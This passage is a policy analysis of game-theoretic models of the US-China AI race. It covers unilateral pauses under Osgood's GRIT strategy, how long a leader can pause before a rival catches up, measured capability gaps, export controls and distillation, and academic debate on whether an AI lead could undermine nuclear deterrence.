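In a long race the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and reciprocity starts to work. Using the paper's values for income, costs and speed, and assuming that nobody detects unsafe work, developers who are always safe prevail only if the risk of disaster is above 64%, while conditional developers prevail above 25%. The 25% threshold is too low, because the payoffs leave out the losses conditional developers would suffer from a disaster when they copy a rival's unsafe behaviour. In a version of the model in which a disaster destroys both sides' earnings, their threshold is 50%, still well below the figure for developers who are always safe.

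In the paper's main example, the prize is 10,000 and the income from each round is 4. With a 60% risk of disaster, unsafe development dominates a race of 100 rounds and safe strategies dominate a race of a million. Rounds don't translate into months or years, but the ratio of the prize to the total income from the rounds is useful. A company is in something like a long race if it expects most of its earnings from products it sells along the way, and in a short one if it expects to stop earning unless it builds the decisive system first, however many years that takes.

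More competitors make safe development harder to sustain in a short race. With five developers, the threshold rises from 78% to 94%, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win. This result assumes that all developers compete equally with one another, which is only roughly true of the leading AI companies. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe play becomes less common if a few developers have many more connections and competitors than the rest.

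### When rivals can watch and answer

Of these models, the closest to Osgood's idea is in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), which examines whether two profit-maximising firms could slow down without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any moment and see what the other is doing.

Safety research can handle AI up to a certain capability, and this threshold rises at a steady rate, slower than the two firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Pacing* means advancing only as fast as the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

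The result depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters arrive if the firms race. For illustration, Fudenberg and Koh let the threshold rise at half of top speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1. There are two cut-offs:

- **Slowing together** gives up half a unit of capability per unit of time, and each unit of joint progress is worth 2 − 1 = 1. The cost is 0.5.
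- **Slowing alone** also gives up half a unit, but the rival advances anyway. Each unit of the firm's own progress is worth 2, so the cost is 1.

If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing, and they cannot pace permanently from an even start. If it is above 1, they cannot keep racing, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, and a firm can't move from one to the other by itself.

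Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a failed attempt to change the pattern. The hazard is 0.9, and the leader is slightly ahead. It paces until its rival catches up, then finds the rival still racing and resumes racing. Its expected profits, relative to its initial rate of profit, are 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, so the unanswered concession lowers expected profits by only 1.5%.

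Under the same assumptions, the leader would receive about 0.370, a gain of 7%, if the rival started pacing after catching up. A leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks the chance that the rival will respond by pacing is better than about one in six. This case is favourable to GRIT, but the result depends heavily on the level of risk. With a hazard of 0.6, still inside the range where both patterns are stable, the leader would lose about 4% by slowing down even if it were certain that the rival would respond by pacing.

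The leader loses in that case because the rival begins to pace only after it has drawn level, so the leader gives up its whole lead by cooperating. If Salib is right that China will not accept permanent second place, the model is realistic on this point, which is unwelcome for any American who thinks a lead gives the United States room to make a concession.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed delay. A firm can therefore race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Below the lower cut-off, firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay. Between the cut-offs, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Above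 the upper cut-off, firms can sustain pacing with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes races more dangerous. But their teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn about each other's later behaviour, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Firms that can respond can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating.

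Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) had modelled firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, and knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain.

In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. The firms always race until disaster if trust is low, but may either stop immediately or race to the end if it is moderate. Better monitoring can do harm when trust is moderate, because firms that can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped are more tempted to let the rival stop first, and GRIT requires one of them to resist that temptation.

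Neither of these models includes a finish line that gives most of the prize to the first firm to reach it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that profits rise smoothly with capability, so a firm that falls slightly behind still earns almost as much as before. This is a large part of why a firm loses so little by slowing down when its rivals don't. The model also treats the speed of safety research as fixed, so a firm that slows down can't use the time to make that research faster.

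### What sets the price of a small step

Osgood wanted the first steps to be small, so the cost of a full pause may be the wrong figure to look at. The payoffs used by Roussel and colleagues can also price a very small one. Suppose both states are racing and one becomes slightly safer and slightly slower. It gains even without an answer if

1 + C > 0.85 × W × (chance of losing) ÷ σ

The left side is the value of avoiding a catastrophe that the state's own AI would have caused. The right side is the value of the speed it gives up. Changing one input at a time shows what matters:

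| Situation | How large C must be for a small lone step to pay |
|---|---|
| Even race, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.25 |
| The winner's advantage is half as large | 1.1 |
| Uncertainty is twice as large | 1.1 |
| The state has a lead of 0.2 | About 0 |

A full pause in the same even race requires a C of 8.9. Small steps sacrifice less, even relative to the safety they add, because a state's caution prevents a catastrophe only if that state wins. Slowing down more makes the state less likely to win, which reduces the value of its caution.

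The last row is the strongest argument from these models against the claim that no concession is safe. A front-runner with a clear lead gains from a small concession even if the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is no worse than losing. But the state has to know it has this lead. If it believes it is ahead when the race is even, the true threshold is 3.25. The front-runner must also recalculate after every step, since an unanswered concession shrinks its lead.

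When the two states are level, halving the prize has the same effect in this formula as doubling the uncertainty of the race. For example, a company competing for half of a market is in the same position as one competing for the whole market in a race twice as uncertain. *Whether arriving first would be decisive* considers how large the prize is.

Restraint can hurt a leading state's chances less when the race depends less on luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is certain to win until it has used up its lead, so it can show some restraint without lowering its chance of winning. But if two rivals are level, even slight restraint by one gives the other the win. How safe a race that depends little on luck looks to a state can therefore depend on the size of its lead.

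### Whose prize a catastrophe destroys

People often assume that a danger to everyone will make everyone careful. In the formula for a small step, it matters who suffers. Take an even, winner-take-all race with σ = 0.1, and suppose that a catastrophe affects:

- **Only the loser.** The winner keeps its prize whatever happens, so it never has a selfish reason to be careful.
- **Only the winner.** A small lone step pays if C is at least 1.9.
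- **Both.** The step pays only if C is at least 3.25.

A state has more reason to be careful if its AI endangers only itself than if it endangers everyone. A state that slows down and loses the race is at least safe from a catastrophe that affects only the winner, but its rival may still cause one that affects both. In Han and colleagues' short races, however, sharing the disaster makes no difference, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose.

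The extreme case appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes a "suicide region" where developers deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI works with a probability of 80%, a failure costs each side 50, and the follower receives 10% of the AI's value. The leader receives the other 90%:

Leader: 0.9 × 0.8 × value − 0.2 × 50 − 1

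Follower: 0.1 × 0.8 × value − 0.2 × 50

Deploying the AI first is better than coming second if the AI's value is above 1.6, but it is better than nobody deploying only if the value is above 15.3. Between these figures, both sides would prefer that nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than come second.

The harm of 50 does not affect the first comparison because it appears in both lines. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a voluntary scheme to close the suicide region, gives the same explanation. Making the harm ten times larger would widen the region without making anyone more willing to come second.

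This follows from the assumption, which may be wrong, that someone will deploy the AI and the risk is the same whoever does. A developer's restraint then can't prevent the catastrophe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a leader lowers the danger immediately by slowing down, because only the most advanced firm creates it. The prospect of losing all future profits in a catastrophe then gives the leader a strong motive to slow down. A follower can't lower the danger by slowing down, because the leader creates the same risk either way.

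Shared danger therefore encourages a unilateral concession only to the extent that the concession makes catastrophe less likely. It could do so directly, as when a clear leader slows down, or through the rival's response. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which presents a model with estimates for today's AI companies, appears in *When one company slows down and its competitors do not*.

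## How long a leader can pause before a rival catches up

A lead is the closest thing an AI developer has to surplus warheads. But a state that scrapped 100 warheads gave up a fixed amount, while a leader that stops work loses more of its lead every month until it resumes. The leader therefore needs to know its *catch-up time*, the number of months a follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped completely.

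### Why a six-month lead could last a year

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that advances in two ways:

- **Own research** closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a.
- **Diffusion** closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. Diffusion is progress from knowledge that originated with the leader, through publication, copying, hiring or theft.

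When the leader halts, the follower gains quickly at first because it still has a lot to copy. As the gap narrows, less is left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch with its own slower research. If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives

Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u = δG₀ ÷ a is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt.

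If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was advancing by a + δG₀ a month, so the raw lead was G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

Catch-up time ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises to 2 if u is 3.9, so the same lead lasts twelve months.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption in Gan's model, not a result. It comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, in which AI forecasters judged that the United States was about four to eight months ahead of China and that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculated how much diffusion would make both judgments true. Diffusion has to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight.

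### Spending the lead in steps

The simplest version of the model keeps both sides' speeds constant. With u at 3.9 and a catch-up time of twelve months, δ is about 0.13 a month. A single halt then has these effects:

| Length of halt | Capability gap left | Catch-up time left |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 92% | 11.5 months |
| 1 month | 84% | 11 months |
| 3 months | 59% | 9 months |
| 6 months | 31% | 6 months |
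| 9 months | 12% | 3 months |
| 12 months | 0% | 0 |

A three-month halt uses up a quarter of the time a rival needs to catch up, but it closes 41% of the gap. The catch-up time matters more for deciding when to restart. How the rivals behave in the meantime depends on the gap, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model two teams have the strongest reason to cut safety when they know they are almost level.

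If the leader then returns to its old pace, the gap reopens. The follower is closer than before, so it has less to copy and advances more slowly than the leader. The leader regains half of its lost lead in about five months, and after a year the gap is back to 92% of its original size.

This weakens one of the objections to going first. The leader reaches every later milestone three months late, but in the long run so does the follower, because the systems it copies arrived late. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about China, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

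Suppose the leader follows GRIT by pausing four times, for longer each time, with three months of normal work between pauses. Suppose also that every answer from the follower turns out to be a sham and it never slows down at all:

| Pause | Gap left at the end | Catch-up time at the end | Catch-up time after three months' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 92% | 11.5 months | 11.7 months |
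| 1 month | 80% | 10.7 months | 11.1 months |
| 2 months | 60% | 9.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 3 months | 41% | 7.2 months | 9.1 months |

The leader has paused for a total of six and a half months and is still comfortably ahead. A single pause of that length would have left it with a catch-up time of 5.5 months.

### When to stop if the rival does not answer

A leader that discovers it has misjudged its rival can't restart instantly. Gan points out that it has to notice the rival's progress and get its own programme running again before the catch-up time is over. Adding a margin for error gives a rule for each new step:

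Longest safe pause = present catch-up time − time to notice − time to restart − margin

Suppose the leader needs two months to notice and one to restart, and keeps three more in case it has overestimated its lead. It should never let its catch-up time fall below six months. In the series above, a fifth pause of four months would leave 5.1 months, so the leader shouldn't take it. It could repeat the three-month pause, which would leave 6.1 months.

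Osgood advised keeping unanswered steps at about the same level of risk, and the rule shows how long a leader can do so. With three months of work between pauses, a leader could repeat one-month pauses indefinitely without its catch-up time falling below 9.3 months, or two-month pauses without it falling below 7.1 months. If the pauses lasted three months, it would have to stop after the third, because a fourth would take its catch-up time below six months. Short pauses are sustainable because a leader keeps its lead as long as its average speed, pauses included, is higher than the speed of the follower's own research, which in this example is only a fifth of the leader's normal speed.

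A leader may notice a rival's progress quickly if the rival releases its models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model. A system that a rival keeps secret could take much longer to detect.

The raw lead is also misleading during a pause. After a three-month halt, the leader is only 3.5 months of normal work ahead, but its raw lead is 6.5 months because it reached the follower's present level that long ago. When the follower drew level, the raw lead would be twelve months, twice what it was at the start. A leader that relied on this measure would think its position was improving until it lost the lead.

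### What shrinks the room

The constant-speed version leaves out the growth of *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use. In Gan's fuller version, compute doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year as a result. Suppose the leader and the follower both pause, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the joint pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

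This result is awkward for GRIT because the danger grows while the exchange is going well. The longer a leader pauses because its rival is cooperating, the less time it has to respond if that cooperation turns out to be false.

A follower with more compute also catches up sooner. If it has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it closes a six-month lead in 4.4 months. This takes less than six months because the follower makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had six months earlier.

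China has much less compute than the United States, but probably more than Gan's main example implies. In that example, the follower does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls, which would put China at about 9% of the American total. In a variant of Gan's model where the follower's own research corresponds to about 7% of the leader's compute, the catch-up time is 9.1 months. The comparison is rough, since several American companies share the country's compute and not all of it goes to research, but it suggests that twelve months is a somewhat high estimate.

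When the leader pauses also matters. Gan's model covers a *takeoff period*, in which AI systems do much of AI research and progress accelerates. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The leader spends 15 of those months on the first half of the capability scale and three on the second. Even if the leader never slows down, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9 months. If the leader pauses late, the follower draws near while both have extremely capable systems.

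A leader that pauses long enough to be overtaken does not necessarily lose the race, however. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts with all the compute it has accumulated and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The leader's loss of first place is permanent only if the follower can do something irreversible while it is ahead. The section *Whether arriving first would be decisive* covers that possibility.

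### Speed limits that raise the danger

A government could also slow its companies down without stopping them. Gan compared several such limits while a follower races, using the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% chance that a full-speed takeoff ends in disaster. The follower adds its own danger, so the total chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both race:

| What the leader does | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI | Total |
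|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Lets only older AI models assist research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| Caps the monthly risk from its own AI | 49% | 47% | 97% |

(Rounding explains why some rows don't add up exactly.)

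The last two limits make the leader's own AI safer but the world more dangerous. Both slow the leader most near the end of the race, when its AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to build an equally powerful system that has had less safety research.

The AI Futures Project favours a cap on risk for almost the same reason that Gan finds it harmful. It wants companies to move slowly late in the takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI can help most with safety research. The two positions are closer than they look, because the cap in Gan's simulation ignores the follower, while the AI Futures Project would relax its cap if China sped up. Gan's result counts against a fixed cap, and a government that could adjust its cap quickly might avoid the problem.

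How a leader uses a pause matters as much as its length. If companies spend a twelve-month pause serving customers and do no safety research, the total chance of a catastrophe is 71%, compared with 29% if they move their researchers' compute to safety.

All the totals are also based on the assumption that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other side, for example by intervening against the rival's AI. If that danger continues, the twelve-month pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. So the case for using a lead to work on safety depends partly on what the leader could do about its rival afterwards, which we can't determine by measuring AI models.

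### How large the lead is

The AI Futures Project's guess of four to eight months agrees with most measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. By July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December, a six-month gap.

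Later estimates differ. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported a four-month gap in September, citing Mozilla. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

The gap depends heavily on the task. In cyber security, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in the same field, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Open-weight models, which anyone can download, include the leading Chinese models.

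Two reasonable measures of a rival's progress can give very different results, as they did for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June, in a public ranking of text models, and suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 other tasks, it never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20.

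CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow a similar pattern. The model matched Claude Opus 4.8 at 91% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, but scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private. Developers can't prepare for a test they have never seen, and easy tests stop separating good models from better ones. The larger gaps on hard and private tests are probably the better guide to how long a leader can pause, because automating AI research is also hard and unfamiliar work.

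Several widely reported figures are percentages:

- Stanford's AI Index gave a gap of 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence gave 6% for June, which *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) describes as a record low.
- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper, gave about 3% in October and also called it the lowest on record.

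Converting percentages like these into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same tests are rising. A few points near the top of a test may represent half a year of progress.

Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones, or eight points on its index. But according to Epoch AI, the leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. Part of the problem, the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, is that companies release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's model rarely has an exact match among the leader's. An analyst has to compare it with the next better model, the next worse one, or a trend line drawn through all of them.

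These measurements support the model's raw lead. None of them tests its catch-up time, because no leading country has ever stopped. Nor has anyone measured how much of China's progress comes from American work, which matters just as much. The table applies Gan's formula to leads within the measured range:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time if diffusion supplies none of the follower's progress | If it supplies half | If it supplies 80% |
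|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8.3 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 12.5 months | 18 months |

A leader that wants to keep a six-month lead can pause for a year in the most favourable case and cannot pause at all in the least favourable. American sources report extensive copying. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign to extract the capabilities of American models through *distillation*, or training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, gaps in export controls and large-scale distillation. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and evidence that copying is common does not show how much of their progress comes from it.

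Theft could also make the calculation irrelevant. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government. A rival that stole the leader's best model would catch up at once, whether or not the leader had paused.

### Building a lead in order to spend it

If only a clear leader can safely show restraint, one response is to enlarge the lead first. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on advanced chips and stopping distillation. It says that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures and governments hesitate to regulate. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

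Gan's model supports part of this argument. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. If the leader uses all the extra time from halving diffusion to pause, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Measures against copying therefore achieve more in these examples than limits on the follower's research, although halving diffusion may be harder.

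The gains are larger if the leader waits. In the constant-speed version, halving diffusion eventually doubles the raw lead to 12 months and the catch-up time to 24, because a follower that copies more slowly falls further behind before it matches the leader's pace again. But only half of the increase in the lead comes in the first ten months, so a country that expects the takeoff period to begin soon may not have time to build up its lead before it needs to use it.

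The main objection is that these measures provoke the rival, as in the spiral Osgood described. China could respond by building more of its own chips and finding ways to do more with fewer. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese companies have already responded to chip restrictions by concentrating on open-source models built on "good enough" technology, and that these models are now widely used across Chinese business and government.

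Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the export controls began. It cites a projection that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It adds that finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, so ingenuity can't fully replace chips.

The measured gap doesn't show whether controls work. Chinese models narrowed the gap in the first half of 2026 while controls were in force, which critics can take as proof that controls fail. Anthropic can answer that the controls had many loopholes. Ahmed's report of a growing gap in November would support Anthropic if the trend lasts.

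In the constant-speed version of the model, a follower would have to respond by making its own research 2.2 times as fast to cancel the long-run effect of halved diffusion. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so the follower would need about five times as much compute. A country with restricted access to chips would find that hard to achieve within a year or two. On the narrow question of how many months a leader can gain, the case for building a lead is stronger than the objection.

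The objection is stronger when it comes to whether the rival will reciprocate. Osgood warned against mixing conciliation with threats, and a rival may well see a campaign to hold back its industry as a threat. A larger lead would let the United States pause for longer, but nothing would oblige it to pause, and China would have to trust American intentions while falling further behind. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, the measures that make an American concession safe also make China less likely to reciprocate.

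Better security at American companies would probably avoid most of this conflict, because it reduces diffusion without denying China anything it could openly buy. The AI Futures Project suggests that a country that slows its AI development while rushing to improve security could even end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, because it would stop building systems that its rival could steal.

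## Whether arriving first would be decisive

In Gan's model, a leader that was overtaken could still finish first, because the follower did nothing permanent while it was ahead. Some writers think that in a real race the first state with sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so a country that fell behind even briefly might lose its independence as well as its lead.

### From a lead of months to dominance

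The argument that arriving first would be decisive starts with AI that does AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies running at once. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, the paper argues, developers would make a decade of progress in a year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old pace, as long as the follower couldn't copy the work or start its own acceleration in the meantime. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in such conditions "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)).

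The leader would then turn its research into weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of superiority. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a *strategic monopoly* could also prevent that retaliation, for example by finding every submarine or shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the first mover might keep its position for years or indefinitely.

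Some evidence supports the claims about acceleration, but little besides scenarios supports the claims about the weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

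*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it caused a leap in military capability and could defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement, and reaching a milestone a week early would not be enough. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly argues that the United States would be unlikely to disempower China if China's AI always stayed nearly as good as America's.

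### What a state must do to escape retaliation

An attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could tolerate. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites unpublished work in which Coates concludes that this is unlikely because several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to undo a second-strike capability:

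| What the attacker does | Main obstacle | Possible countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys all the weapons in a first strike | It must find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment | Decoys, jamming, more launchers |
| Cuts off the order to retaliate | Networks have backups, and nobody can test malware on the real target | Sealed instructions on submarines, automatic launch systems |
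| Shoots down the retaliation | Even a few missiles that get through could destroy cities | More missiles, decoys, other ways to deliver a bomb |

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of the wakes that submarines leave. But a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could still face disaster.

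Small errors add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the target has 100 separate launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.99^100 = 37%

If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of destroying each of about 100 launchers, and each outcome were independent, it would have roughly a 90% chance of destroying them all. Real failures would not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine and a good decoy might protect many of them.

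A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the prize that would justify a nuclear first strike. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, it is

Prize needed = harm from retaliation × chance of failure ÷ chance of success

An attack with a 37% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 1.7 times as valuable as retaliation is harmful. With a 90% chance, the prize need be only about a tenth as valuable. An attacker would therefore have to know its chance of success, but it could not rehearse the attack to find out. The same paper assumes that no such deterrent exists in a race to AGI, on the disputed premise that the first side to succeed dominates the other completely.

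The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest argument that deterrence would survive. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and that even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the odds without real-world tests. A threatened state could also respond in many ways, such as moving missile submarines into large lakes, hiding weapons on the seabed or in orbit, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

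Fearon makes one exception, for AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders or officers. He thinks planners who assume AI can do anything physics permits will find no sensible policy. This is a good reason to plan for more limited capabilities, though it doesn't show that AI will stay within them. His countermeasures also have dangers. Hiding nuclear weapons in foreign cities might preserve deterrence and still make the world much less safe.

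### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that the obstacles are mostly financial. He uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, defence would cost a tenth as much as attack.

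Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A leader could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral objection to using nuclear weapons.

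His numbers don't fully support his conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the price of the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, but his example of a bargain requires a hundredfold saving.

Even a tenfold saving looks hard to reach, judging by the company accounts Pimpale cites. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of spending at the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs, which include assembly, materials and launches, by about 70 to 80%. He does give reasons to expect some savings there. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

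Even at equal prices, an attacker that AI had made much richer would have an advantage because it could outspend its rival. So Pimpale shows how a large and lasting AI lead could endanger deterrence, but he gives much less reason to fear that a lead of a few months could.

### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If those states adapt too slowly, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Something like this happened from the 1960s to the 1980s. The US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but it never tracked them well enough for a disarming strike.

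Defenders can be slow. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If research sped up tenfold, 11 years of progress would take about 13 months. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because technology advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their weapons in time, and that AI may end this.

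But an attacker has to build its weapons too. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use the weapon. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection, expects that militaries and economies would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. The leader's knowledge may spread in the meantime, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

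The most dangerous window would be one that needed little new hardware. Rivals can see a country launch thousands of satellites or interceptors, but they might not notice if its AI suddenly became much better at finding submarines in data it already collected. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. An AI breakthrough is unlikely to leave such a clear trace.

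A state with a temporary advantage might not use it. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did and never launched a preventive attack. Winter-Levy thinks that ethics, public opinion and the fear of starting another war all held it back. A president who relied on AI to locate every Chinese warhead before an attack would also risk losing American cities if the AI was wrong.

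### What a country could still lose

How much retaliation is tolerable is a political question. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons achieves little, since the other 10% would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured *damage limitation*, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that takes this view could gain useful leverage from AI well before it could carry out a perfect first strike. This argument is close to Kroenig's about nuclear superiority and is open to the same objection.

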